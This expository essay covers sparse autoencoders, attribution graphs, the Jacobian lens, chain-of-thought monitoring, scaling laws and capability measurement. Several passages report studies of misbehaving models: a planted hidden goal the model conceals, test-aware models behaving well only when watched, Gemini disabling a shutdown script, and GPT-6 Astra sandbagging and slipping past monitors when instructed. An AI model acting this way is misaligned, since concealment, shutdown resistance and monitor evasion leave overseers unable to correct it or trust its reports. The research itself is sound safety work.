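The reconstruction term measures the squared distance between the real activation $h$ and the rebuilt version $\hat{h}$, which is the sum without the error. The sparsity term penalizes every active feature, and the researcher sets the size of the penalty with $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is too low, the autoencoder rebuilds the activation well but uses too many features for anyone to interpret the result. If it is too high, each description is short but leaves out too much. After training, researchers look at the texts that activate each feature and label the feature.

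The choice of method matters a good deal. The sparsity term makes all the weights a little too small, so some designs drop it and keep only the $K$ most active features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, describes a test of this design on artificial data made from 128 known features. The design recovered 98.4% of them with $K$ set to 20, but only 23.4% with $K$ set to 50. Researchers can't check recovery this way in a language model because they have no list of its true features.

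Labels can also mislead. In several settings, autoencoders fitted to a network with random parameters, which had learned nothing, scored about as well on standard measures of interpretability as those fitted to a trained network. A good score therefore doesn't prove that a feature reflects something the model learned. A better test is to use the label to predict which new texts will activate the feature, including texts chosen to expose errors in the label.

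Larger autoencoders find concepts in the leftover error that smaller ones missed, so the error isn't just noise. It might contain a feature for, say, deceiving the user, and nobody knows how small the error has to be before an auditor can safely say that a model has no such feature.

The dictionaries have grown quickly. In October 2023, Anthropic published features from a one-layer model. By March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues were studying Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features from a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. Amodei gave a figure of over 30 million for Claude 3 Sonnet and estimated that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, 30 million would be about 3% of them. That percentage is very rough because researchers choose the dictionary's size, and a larger dictionary often splits one concept into several narrower features.

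### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues study how a model gets from a question to an answer, which a list of features doesn't show. They use attribution graphs, diagrams that show which features influenced which others on one prompt.

To make one, researchers first build a replacement model, in which features replace the original neurons and do roughly the same job. The two models differ slightly on any prompt, so the researchers add error nodes that make up the difference but that no one can interpret. They also copy, without explaining, the original model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier words each word draws on. They trace the influences back from the answer, remove the weak ones and group similar features by hand.

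In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to finish a sentence about the capital of the state that Dallas is in, and answered "Austin". The model could have worked this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it could have memorised a similar sentence. A graph of the model's features shows "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combine with features for saying a capital to push the model towards "Austin". The graph also shows a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two steps.

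The graph describes the replacement model, and the real model might work differently, so the researchers tested the graph by changing features in the real model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, found using a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identifies the state as a middle step, because swapping the state features wouldn't produce the matching capital if the model had only memorised a sentence about Dallas.

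The same method revealed some planning. Asked for a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

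These are the successful cases, but Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is their own judgement, not a measured accuracy, and they add that even in the successful cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Changing a feature and getting the expected result doesn't prove that the model normally uses that feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which researchers changed a model's answer by editing a direction that seemed to represent a concept. Part of that direction tracked the concept but had no effect on the output, while the other part could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit connected the two and changed the answer by a route the model hadn't been using. Conversely, blocking the route a model normally uses might change nothing, because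 the model may have other ways to reach the same answer.

### Hunting for a planted flaw

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set up an auditing game to find out whether these tools help anyone discover a problem. They trained a model to have a hidden goal, then asked teams who didn't know the goal to find it.

The goal involved reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The researchers gave the model documents about a fictional study claiming that reward models had odd preferences, such as liking chocolate in every recipe. They then trained it to satisfy some of these preferences but not others, and penalised it for mentioning any of the preferences. The model began to satisfy the others too. It had apparently learned to please reward models in general, and it did not disclose this when asked.

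Three of the four teams worked out what was wrong with the model. They had access to its internals and training data, and some made good use of sparse autoencoders. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed. This suggests that access helps, but it doesn't show how much of the help came from interpretability. The training data contained the documents about the fictional study, so a team could make a lot of progress with a clever text search. Training data probably wouldn't include documents describing a real flaw.

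Lindsey and colleagues later examined the same kind of model with attribution graphs. They found a feature for the reward models' supposed preferences and tested it on 100 short questions and statements. The feature was active in all 100 when they were laid out as a conversation between a person and an assistant, but in only one without that layout. The preferences had become part of the assistant character, whatever the topic.

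One of the preferences was for poems that end with an extra verse about the poem. When the researchers suppressed the relevant features, the probability that the model would start such a verse fell from about 48% to 12%. The chocolate habit instead depended mostly on a direct link from recipes to chocolate, which training had apparently built in separately. An auditor who removed only the general habit might therefore leave this one mostly in place. But the researchers already knew the model's goal when they drew the graphs, so this tested their ability to explain the goal more than their ability to detect it.

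### Comparisons with simpler tools

Sparse autoencoders have often done badly in comparisons with simpler methods for the same job, so they may not be worth the extra effort even when they are useful.

One of these involved probes, simple classifiers that use a model's activations to predict something, such as whether a user has harmful intentions. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that a probe restricted to about 20 readable features could fit its training data but did clearly worse than an ordinary probe on data of a different kind. The team had expected the restricted probe to do better on such data because it would have less chance to pick up accidental patterns.

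Lamsiyah and colleagues report a similar result for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. In a test of steering a Llama model to answer in a chosen language, a direction calculated directly from the activations scored 84.5, and one calculated from autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole difference. In other studies, autoencoders looked useful until researchers compared them with stronger alternatives.

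Labelled features have been more useful for finding things nobody was looking for. Researchers who know what they want to detect can collect examples of it and train a probe, but when they don't know what is wrong with a model, a list of labelled features can help them decide where to look.

Simple steering produced the clearest practical success for research on model internals. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved impeccably when it recognised one, so the tests were measuring evaluation awareness as much as alignment.

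Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried to reduce that awareness. They used a steering vector $v$, a direction that tracks a concept. A common way to find one is to average the activations for texts that involve the concept and subtract the average for similar texts that don't. The team then subtracted the vector from the model's activations while it took the tests:

$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. With evaluation awareness partly suppressed, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases.

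The tests put the model in contrived situations, so the 8% rate may not hold in ordinary use. The vector might also have contained traces of other concepts, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behaviour the team measured. DeepMind's researchers raised this possibility but doubted it was the explanation. Even so, the result shows that a model can pass its tests and still have a problem, and that access to its internals can help expose it. The researchers did not need to explain how the model recognised tests, and directions taken from sparse autoencoders worked no better than the simple vector.

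### Why Google DeepMind changed its goal

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up on fully reverse-engineering neural networks. It would instead work on problems that seemed important for making advanced AI safe, using whatever methods worked.

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping to break any activation into readable parts. They steadily reduced the error for a given number of active features, but it was unclear what a smaller error allowed anyone to do. Eliminating the error would have been wonderful but was very unrealistic. They learned much more from tests with a definite result, such as the one with the probes, and thought they would have changed course sooner if they had run such tests from the start.

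The team had also come to think that networks contain some clear structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that improve performance but are hard to explain. The field's successes came from the clear structure. Researchers had made little progress on the rest, but the team thought it could do a lot of good without understanding those rules.

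A third reason was that AI itself had changed. Models now did troubling things that researchers could study directly, and simple methods were often enough. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems on a computer and was warned that the machine would shut down before it could finish. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script. Without examining any of the model's internal features, the team found confusion in its written reasoning about which instruction mattered more. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. Some OpenAI coding models later resisted shutdown occasionally even with the clearer instruction.

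The team now tries to check its work against "proxy tasks", which resemble a problem that matters for safety and have a measurable result. One example is finding the planted goal in the auditing game. The team recommends pausing curiosity-driven research after a few weeks to see whether the findings help with any such task. This advice set off a dispute about how scientists make discoveries.

There is still a good case for continuing the more ambitious work. The DeepMind team can't rule out that it would succeed with more time and money, and accepts that some of the field should keep trying. Basic research sometimes proves useful in ways nobody could have predicted. Researchers who judge every project by whether it improves a score may also stop noticing whether they have learned anything, because a method can improve the score without explaining the model.

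If a model's normal behaviour comes from clear structure, its strangest mistakes may well come from the long tail of messy rules, and a rare mistake could be the dangerous one. An explanation that covers only the clear structure would be of limited help in ruling that out. This is a reason to want a complete explanation, but it does not show that researchers can get one. Barez and colleagues treat the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as separate lines of research, alongside four others, and list when mechanistic understanding is necessary as an open problem. They also warn that a partial or mistaken explanation can give people false confidence.

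DeepMind's decision seems reasonable for a team that wants to reduce risks from the models of the next few years. It is weaker as a judgment of the whole field because it is based mainly on two or three years of work with one family of methods.

### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which presented a different way to read activations. They looked for concepts that a model could put into words, whether or not it does.

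Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a tiny change to an activation in the middle of the network would affect what the model says later. For any single prompt, the effect depends on what the text happens to be about. They therefore average it over a thousand prompts and over many positions in each:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

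The fraction measures how much the final-layer activation at position $t'$ changes in response to a slight change in the activation at layer $\ell$, at the same or an earlier position $t$. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's last step, which turns activations into scores for words. This gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, immediately or later. J-space is their name for the part of a model's activity that a small number of these word directions can account for.

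When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted to five. As it did, the lens showed words such as "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness", none of which appeared in the answer. When the model read a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish". If the researchers swapped this for "French", the model named French as the language and gave the franc as the old currency, but it kept writing in Spanish. Anthropic reports that when researchers stopped Claude from using its J-space altogether, it still interacted normally but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions".

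The lens would be very useful for audits because it seems to show what a model is deliberately reasoning about and leave out routine work such as grammar. In safety tests, it showed words about manipulation and leverage that did not appear in the model's output. It also showed words such as "fake" when the model was in a test, and removing these sometimes led the model to behave harmfully. In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick".

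Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, whom Anthropic invited to comment, point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance in any layer, so most of the model's activity lies outside it. The swap experiments show that a small part of the activity can decide an answer, so the larger share isn't necessarily more important. But a harmful habit that has become routine might never appear in the J-space.

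Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote the most detailed technical assessment. He reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from a different developer, and was convinced that models keep intermediate results in something like a working memory. His replication makes the discovery considerably stronger than a result about Claude alone. He was more reserved about the lens, which only covers concepts that match a single token in the model's vocabulary. He expects it to miss important things and raise many false alarms. He would use it to generate possible explanations of strange behaviour, which an auditor would then have to check by other means.

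Nanda also doubts the experiments on evaluation awareness. Removing the word "fake" from the J-space may simply make the model less likely to write "fake", and what a model writes affects what it does next. He still expects some real effect, because the unedited model never resorted to blackmail in the tests, even when it hadn't mentioned being tested.

The Jacobian lens shows what a model is holding in its working memory, but not how the model computed it. The lens doesn't bring researchers much closer to fully reverse-engineering models, but it suggests that they may be able to read some of the most important parts of a model's activity without explaining the rest.

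### Written reasoning as evidence

Most people who monitor AI systems use a much simpler method, which is to read the reasoning that many models now write out before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning a chain of thought, and anyone with access can read it. The shutdown experiment with Gemini shows how much it can reveal.

A model's written reasoning is likely to be informative because the model needs it to solve long problems. Each time the model produces a token, its activations pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of computation it can do. On a long problem, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Nanda sees this as the main reason that monitoring works, and expects monitoring to work less well as models become able to do more steps without writing anything.

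But written reasoning isn't always an accurate record, even on short problems. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added numbers using separate circuits for the last digit and for the rough size of the answer. Dehaene and colleagues note that this had little to do with the method the model described when asked. In another case, someone had suggested an answer, and the model worked backwards from it, making up an intermediate value that would lead to it. To a reader, this would have looked like an ordinary calculation.

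According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-signed a 2025 paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. In September 2026, the company reported that this method had become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating.

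OpenAI tested this by telling Astra to avoid detection. Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got past them on sabotage tasks. The company found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in innocent-looking text, which may mean it can only evade monitors on tasks that need little reasoning. These tests show what Astra can do when instructed, which may differ from what it does on its own.

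OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but if the system that raises the flags relies partly on written reasoning, some of the improvement could come from Astra revealing less in that reasoning. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

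The reason for the change is less clear. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* mentions a report that OpenAI had used a new technique that may have made Astra's thinking less transparent. OpenAI disputes this, saying that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but that nobody intended this. Fortune (2026) identifies the technique as a looped transformer, which can run activations through the same layers several times and so do more computation before writing a word. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent. If other companies adopt and extend the design, models may eventually reason in ways that people can't read at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

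Pachocki told reporters that he expects models' reasoning to keep getting harder to monitor. That would make tools like the Jacobian lens more valuable, and Nanda hopes they can serve as a backup when models write down little of their reasoning. But the lens translates activations into words, and nobody knows how well that will work on models trained at length to reason without words.

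## What theory can predict before a model is trained

Researchers can only examine a model's activations once the model exists, and by then its developer has already spent the money and training has already given the model its abilities and faults. A theory of training would let developers predict some of these in advance. They already have one useful piece of such a theory, a formula that predicts the loss of a large language model from experiments on small ones.

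### A formula for the loss

A scaling law relates a model's loss to its size and to the amount of training it gets. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, note that such curves have held while the scale of training grew more than ten-million-fold. The best-known version comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

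$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. The two fractions shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, several different words could follow "My favourite colour is".

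Nobody can yet work out the five constants from first principles, so researchers train many small models, record the loss of each, and choose the constants that fit best. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) corrected their constants to $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$ and $B = 2085.43$, with exponents $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $\beta = 0.3658$.

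For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the parameter term is 0.081 and the data term is 0.075, so the predicted loss is 1.974. Doubling $N$ to 140 billion lowers the parameter term to 0.064 and the predicted loss to 1.956. The table also gives the result of doubling the data instead, and the same calculations with the 2022 constants.

| Model | Loss, 2024 constants | Loss, 2022 constants |
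|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.974 | 1.921 |
| 140 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.956 | 1.903 |
| 70 billion parameters, 2.8 trillion tokens | 1.957 | 1.895 |

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 1.974 therefore corresponds to a typical probability of 13.9%, and 1.956 to 14.1%, which is a small gain for roughly twice the computation. Halving the parameter term would take about seven times as many parameters.

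The formula has still been very useful, because developers could use it to improve a model's design before training it. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded from their small models that developers were making models too big for their training data, and that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. They tested this by training Chinchilla, which used the same amount of computation as an earlier model called Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tasks, and also beat a model with 530 billion parameters.

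The constants in the 2022 formula were less trustworthy than the advice. Besiroglu and colleagues didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 data points from the colours of dots in a published graph, and found that the formula fitted them badly. The software that searched for the best constants had stopped too early because the 2022 researchers had averaged the errors instead of adding them, which one of them later confirmed. Their paper also rounded an exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. Margins of error as narrow as those it stated would have required about 600,000 training runs.

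These errors changed the formula's recommendation. The 2022 constants favor adding data over adding parameters, with an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected constants give about 20, which matches the ratio used for Chinchilla and the ratio implied by the original team's other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later confirmed this advice.

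Extrapolation remains risky. *Conformalized Scaling Laws* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) shows that the usual margins of error are too narrow for models well beyond the range of the experiments, even though companies use these predictions for decisions worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The shape of the formula is also open to dispute. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula, and in one comparison its error on the models furthest beyond the experimental range was about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's. But when the researchers fitted both formulas to a fuller set of training runs, the errors were nearly the same.

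### What a lower loss leaves out

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it can hide almost anything that is rare. Suppose one training token in 10,000 is the answer to an addition problem. A model that goes from giving the right answer a probability of 1% to giving it 99% has learned to add. Its average loss falls by

$$\frac{\ln(0.99 / 0.01)}{10{,}000} \approx 0.0005$$

which is about a fortieth of the gain from doubling the parameters in the earlier example. A developer who knew the future loss to three decimal places couldn't tell from it whether the model would be able to add.

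Two models with almost the same loss can also differ substantially in what they can do, according to earlier work reviewed in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026). The formula covers only the stage of training in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss it predicts, $L$, does not measure honesty. Later training, on good answers and rewards, does much to determine whether a model flatters its users, refuses dangerous requests or hides what it is doing.

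### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

A well-known dispute over the gap between loss and ability began in 2022, when Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By their definition, nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. In one of their examples, a test of short sums such as adding three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then did much better. Google's LaMDA models improved sharply only at 68 billion.

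Their best example may be a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given a single example. Its developers, who knew the model as well as anyone, suspected the basic design and suggested trying another. But Google later scored above chance with a similar design, just by making the model bigger.

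In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability $p$, independently of the others. If the answer has five digits and only a perfect answer counts, the model's score is $p^5$. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score goes from 3% to 33% to 77%, so steady improvement on single digits looks like a sudden leap. Quanta Magazine reports that when the team scored addition digit by digit, the improvement was gradual.

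Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this explanation. They warned that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual progress, and found that on six of their tasks the loss improved even in small models whose scores were flat. But they didn't think scoring fully explained the jumps, because scores also jumped on tasks where the model only picks from a few options. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the explanation on two large multiple-choice exams. It replaced right-or-wrong scoring with the probability the model gave to the correct answer, which can rise smoothly. That probability still jumped when the model's overall loss fell below a certain level.

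So scoring explains some of the sudden abilities but not all of them. Barez and colleagues agree, and add that researchers have seen sharp changes inside networks during a single training run. Whether a model gains an ability may also depend partly on its random starting parameters. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes results in which models that differed only in these parameters split into a group that had an ability and a group that didn't.

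Even where Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a smooth curve only helps a forecaster who measures the right thing in advance. That is easy for addition, where each digit of the answer can be scored separately. It is much less clear what the equivalent partial measure would be for breaking into a computer network or talking someone out of their savings. People who use a model to do sums also care about whether the whole answer is right, and by that measure the improvement really is sudden.

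### Forecasting one task at a time

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how often such forecasts succeed. They checked whether performance on 46 tasks from an earlier study improved in a regular way as the loss fell. It did on 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, performance got worse, rose and then fell, jumped, or showed no clear trend.

Small changes to an experiment could also change the result. On one question-answering task, which of two training datasets looked better depended on the text used to measure the loss. On a test of common sense, performance rose and fell in one project but followed a clean curve in another, which differed in the number of answer choices and in other ways. Lourie and colleagues caution that their data came from just two projects, and that better methods may make forecasts more reliable.

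A team at Apple was more optimistic. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and predicted test scores directly from the amount of computing used in training:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

$Q$ is the accuracy, adjusted so that guessing counts as zero, and $C$ is the computing budget. $A$ and $\alpha$ differ for each test. For example, if a model scores 50% and $\alpha$ is 0.2, using ten times as much computing should raise its score to about 65%. The team fitted the formula on smaller models and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing. Across 12 popular tests, the average error was about 2 percentage points. The largest was 5.6 points, on school maths problems.

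These results conflict less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues used one consistent training recipe and well-established tests, as a company could when forecasting its own next model. They also left out of their fits any model that scored less than 5 points above guessing, because such scores were too noisy. That is sensible for fitting an accurate curve, but it means the method can predict little about tasks on which every existing model fails, which are the tasks where a sudden ability would be a surprise. The extrapolation of 6.7 times was also fairly short, less than the gap of about eight times between the two Google models on either side of the Word in Context jump.

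*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a finding that models with the same loss have much the same abilities, even if they differ in size and design, as long as they were trained on the same data. A developer who changes the data for the next model can't rely on loss alone to predict its abilities.

Forecasts can also be accurate without any theory. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict models' performance on 66 tasks from their earlier scores and their losses on individual tokens. The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard formula, and it also worked for model families that weren't in its training data. This is purely behavioural prediction, since nobody can interpret the forecasting network either.

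For safety, the most useful forecast may be the highest score a new model is likely to reach, which a regulator would often rather know than its expected score. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses many existing models to estimate how high scores tend to go for a given amount of computing, after the later rounds of training. These estimates apply only to tests that already exist.

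### Learning mechanics

All these formulas summarise measurements. They resemble Kepler's laws, which described how planets move decades before Newton explained why. Simon and colleagues make this comparison too, and expect a theory, which they call "learning mechanics", to provide the explanation. They cite five bodies of work as evidence that it is emerging.

Researchers can write down and exactly solve equations for how some simplified networks learn. In these networks, the output is only a weighted sum of the inputs. They learn the strongest pattern in the data first, then the next strongest, and so on. More realistic networks often learn simple things first too, but nobody has a general solution for them.

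Researchers also study networks with infinitely many neurons per layer, much as physicists treat a gas as if it had infinitely many molecules. These networks behave in one of two ways, depending on how their output is scaled. In the "lazy" case, the network learns through a huge number of tiny adjustments that hardly change its internal features, while in the "rich" case it develops new features. Networks of ordinary size show the same contrast.

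Further evidence comes from behaviour that different models share. Simon and colleagues describe how different language models develop similar internal representations, and how image generators with different designs produce almost identical pictures from the same random starting noise. If design details matter so little, a simple theory might cover many systems.

The other two bodies of work are simple laws found by experiment, such as the scaling laws, and theories of hyperparameters, which are the settings developers choose before training. Each has produced an idea simple enough to work through.

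The edge of stability is one of the laws. It concerns sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves in its most curved direction. Imagine a network with a single parameter $\theta$ and the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}s\theta^2$, a valley with sharpness $s$ and its lowest point at zero. The slope is $s\theta$, so the ordinary update rule gives

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta s\,\theta^{(t)} = (1 - \eta s)\,\theta^{(t)}$$

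With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1 and a sharpness $s$ of 15, each step multiplies $\theta$ by −0.5, so $\theta$ overshoots the minimum but gets closer to it. With a sharpness of 25, each step multiplies $\theta$ by −1.5, so $\theta$ overshoots and moves further from it every time. The boundary is at $s = 2/\eta$, which is 20 here.

In experiments with real networks, the sharpness climbs during training until it reaches about $2/\eta$ and then stays there. Theorists have worked out why it stops rising. A real loss isn't a perfect valley, and once the parameters start to bounce, the bouncing pushes them towards flatter ground. Their equations closely match the path that parameters take in experiments. The learning rate therefore affects which solution the network ends up with, as well as how fast it trains. But nobody has explained quantitatively why the sharpness rises in realistic networks.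 The theory is also most complete for training that uses the whole dataset at every step, which isn't how developers train language models.

The other idea is more practical. A developer has to choose a learning rate, and the usual way is to try several. Nobody can afford that for a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the best value for a small network is often wrong for a large one. To see why, consider a neuron that adds up signals from 1,000 others, and suppose that one training step changes each connection enough to add 0.001 to the total. The changes all push in the same direction, so the total moves by 1. With 10,000 inputs and the same learning rate, it would move by 10, which might wreck the training. The remedy is to write the learning rate as

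$$\eta = \eta_0 \times \text{width}^{\,c}$$

where width is the number of neurons in a layer. In this example $c$ is −1, so a network ten times as wide gets a tenth of the learning rate. Developers can then find the best $\eta_0$ on a cheap model and reuse it on an expensive one. The full method, called maximal update parameterisation, works out the right exponents for every part of the network so that it stays in the "rich" case however wide it gets. Krajewski and colleagues used a simplified version of it to set the learning rate for their own models. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics strictly applies only to extremely wide networks, and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well in practice.

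### Doubts about the project

Simon and colleagues acknowledge that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning" and that developers found most of their methods by trial and error. Even the scaling laws, the most successful part of the theory, depend on constants that researchers have to measure.

Capable people have looked for a theory for decades without finding one, which a sceptic might take as evidence that the project is hopeless. Simon and colleagues reply that the systems worth explaining are recent, that experiments on them need few resources and give precise results, and that other sciences also took decades. This is a fair answer to the objection, but it gives no reason to expect results soon.

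Some critics think language models are too complicated for a theory. The reply is that a theory of one part can be useful without a theory of the whole, as learning-rate transfer shows. Others say researchers need a theory of data instead, since the data determines most of what a network learns. Simon and colleagues want a theory of data together with a theory of how networks learn from it.

A more recent objection is that AI systems will work out the theory before people do. The authors instead expect people working with AI to make the main discoveries, at least for a while. They add that overseeing AI systems will require a theory humans can follow, unless people are willing to let the systems police themselves. That argument holds even if the authors are wrong about who will make the discoveries.

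For safety, the most serious objection is that a theory of parameters and learning rates is too low-level to describe a model's high-level behaviour, which is what matters. Simon and colleagues largely agree. They place learning mechanics furthest from the study of a model's goals and personality, with interpretability in between, and hope that the theory will help by giving interpretability a firmer basis. For example, most tools for reading activations rely on the assumption that concepts correspond to directions. If a theory could show when training produces such directions, auditors would know when to distrust their tools. Simon and colleagues also argue that governments will find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe.

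These are hopes for a later stage of the theory. The parts that work today mostly help developers decide how large a model to build, how much data to give it and how fast to train it. They make capable models cheaper to produce, so for now the theory probably does more to speed up development than to help anyone judge whether those models are safe.

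## How the pace of understanding compares with the pace of capability

If theory currently helps developers build models more than it helps anyone judge them, capability may be advancing faster than scientific understanding. To check, researchers would need to measure both. They have several measures of capability, all with known faults, but no accepted measure of understanding.

### How fast capability is growing

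METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by the length of the tasks a system can complete. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software and research tasks, then had AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each model they fitted a curve of this form:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

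Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon $h$ is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If $h$ is two hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the AI works, and agents usually finish several times faster than a person would. It is also an average over very uneven results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on a third of tasks of about that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

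Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with a larger set of tasks. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024. Much of the difference came from the choice of tasks, which lowered one horizon estimate for GPT-4 by 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%.

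By then the best models failed few of METR's tasks. The January set had 228 tasks, only 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the other 26. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, its time horizon was about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that any value above 16 hours was unreliable.

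METR published an update with much longer tasks in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they could finish was doubling every 3.6 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who wrote the update, warn in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is the amount of human work required. Timing three specialists on each of 50 week-long tasks would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work.

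The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. It gives each model a capability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$, and looks for the values that best fit the scores:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

The constant $\alpha$ measures how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If $\alpha$ is 1, a model whose capability rises from $D$ in steps of one will score 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. Near the top, a large improvement barely changes the score, so the index needs ever harder benchmarks.

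Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. Ramez Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that each doubling of the time horizon at 80% success has come with a gain of about five points. Together, these figures imply 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's figure. However, the two measures don't independently confirm each other, because the five-point rule comes from models that METR had already tested.

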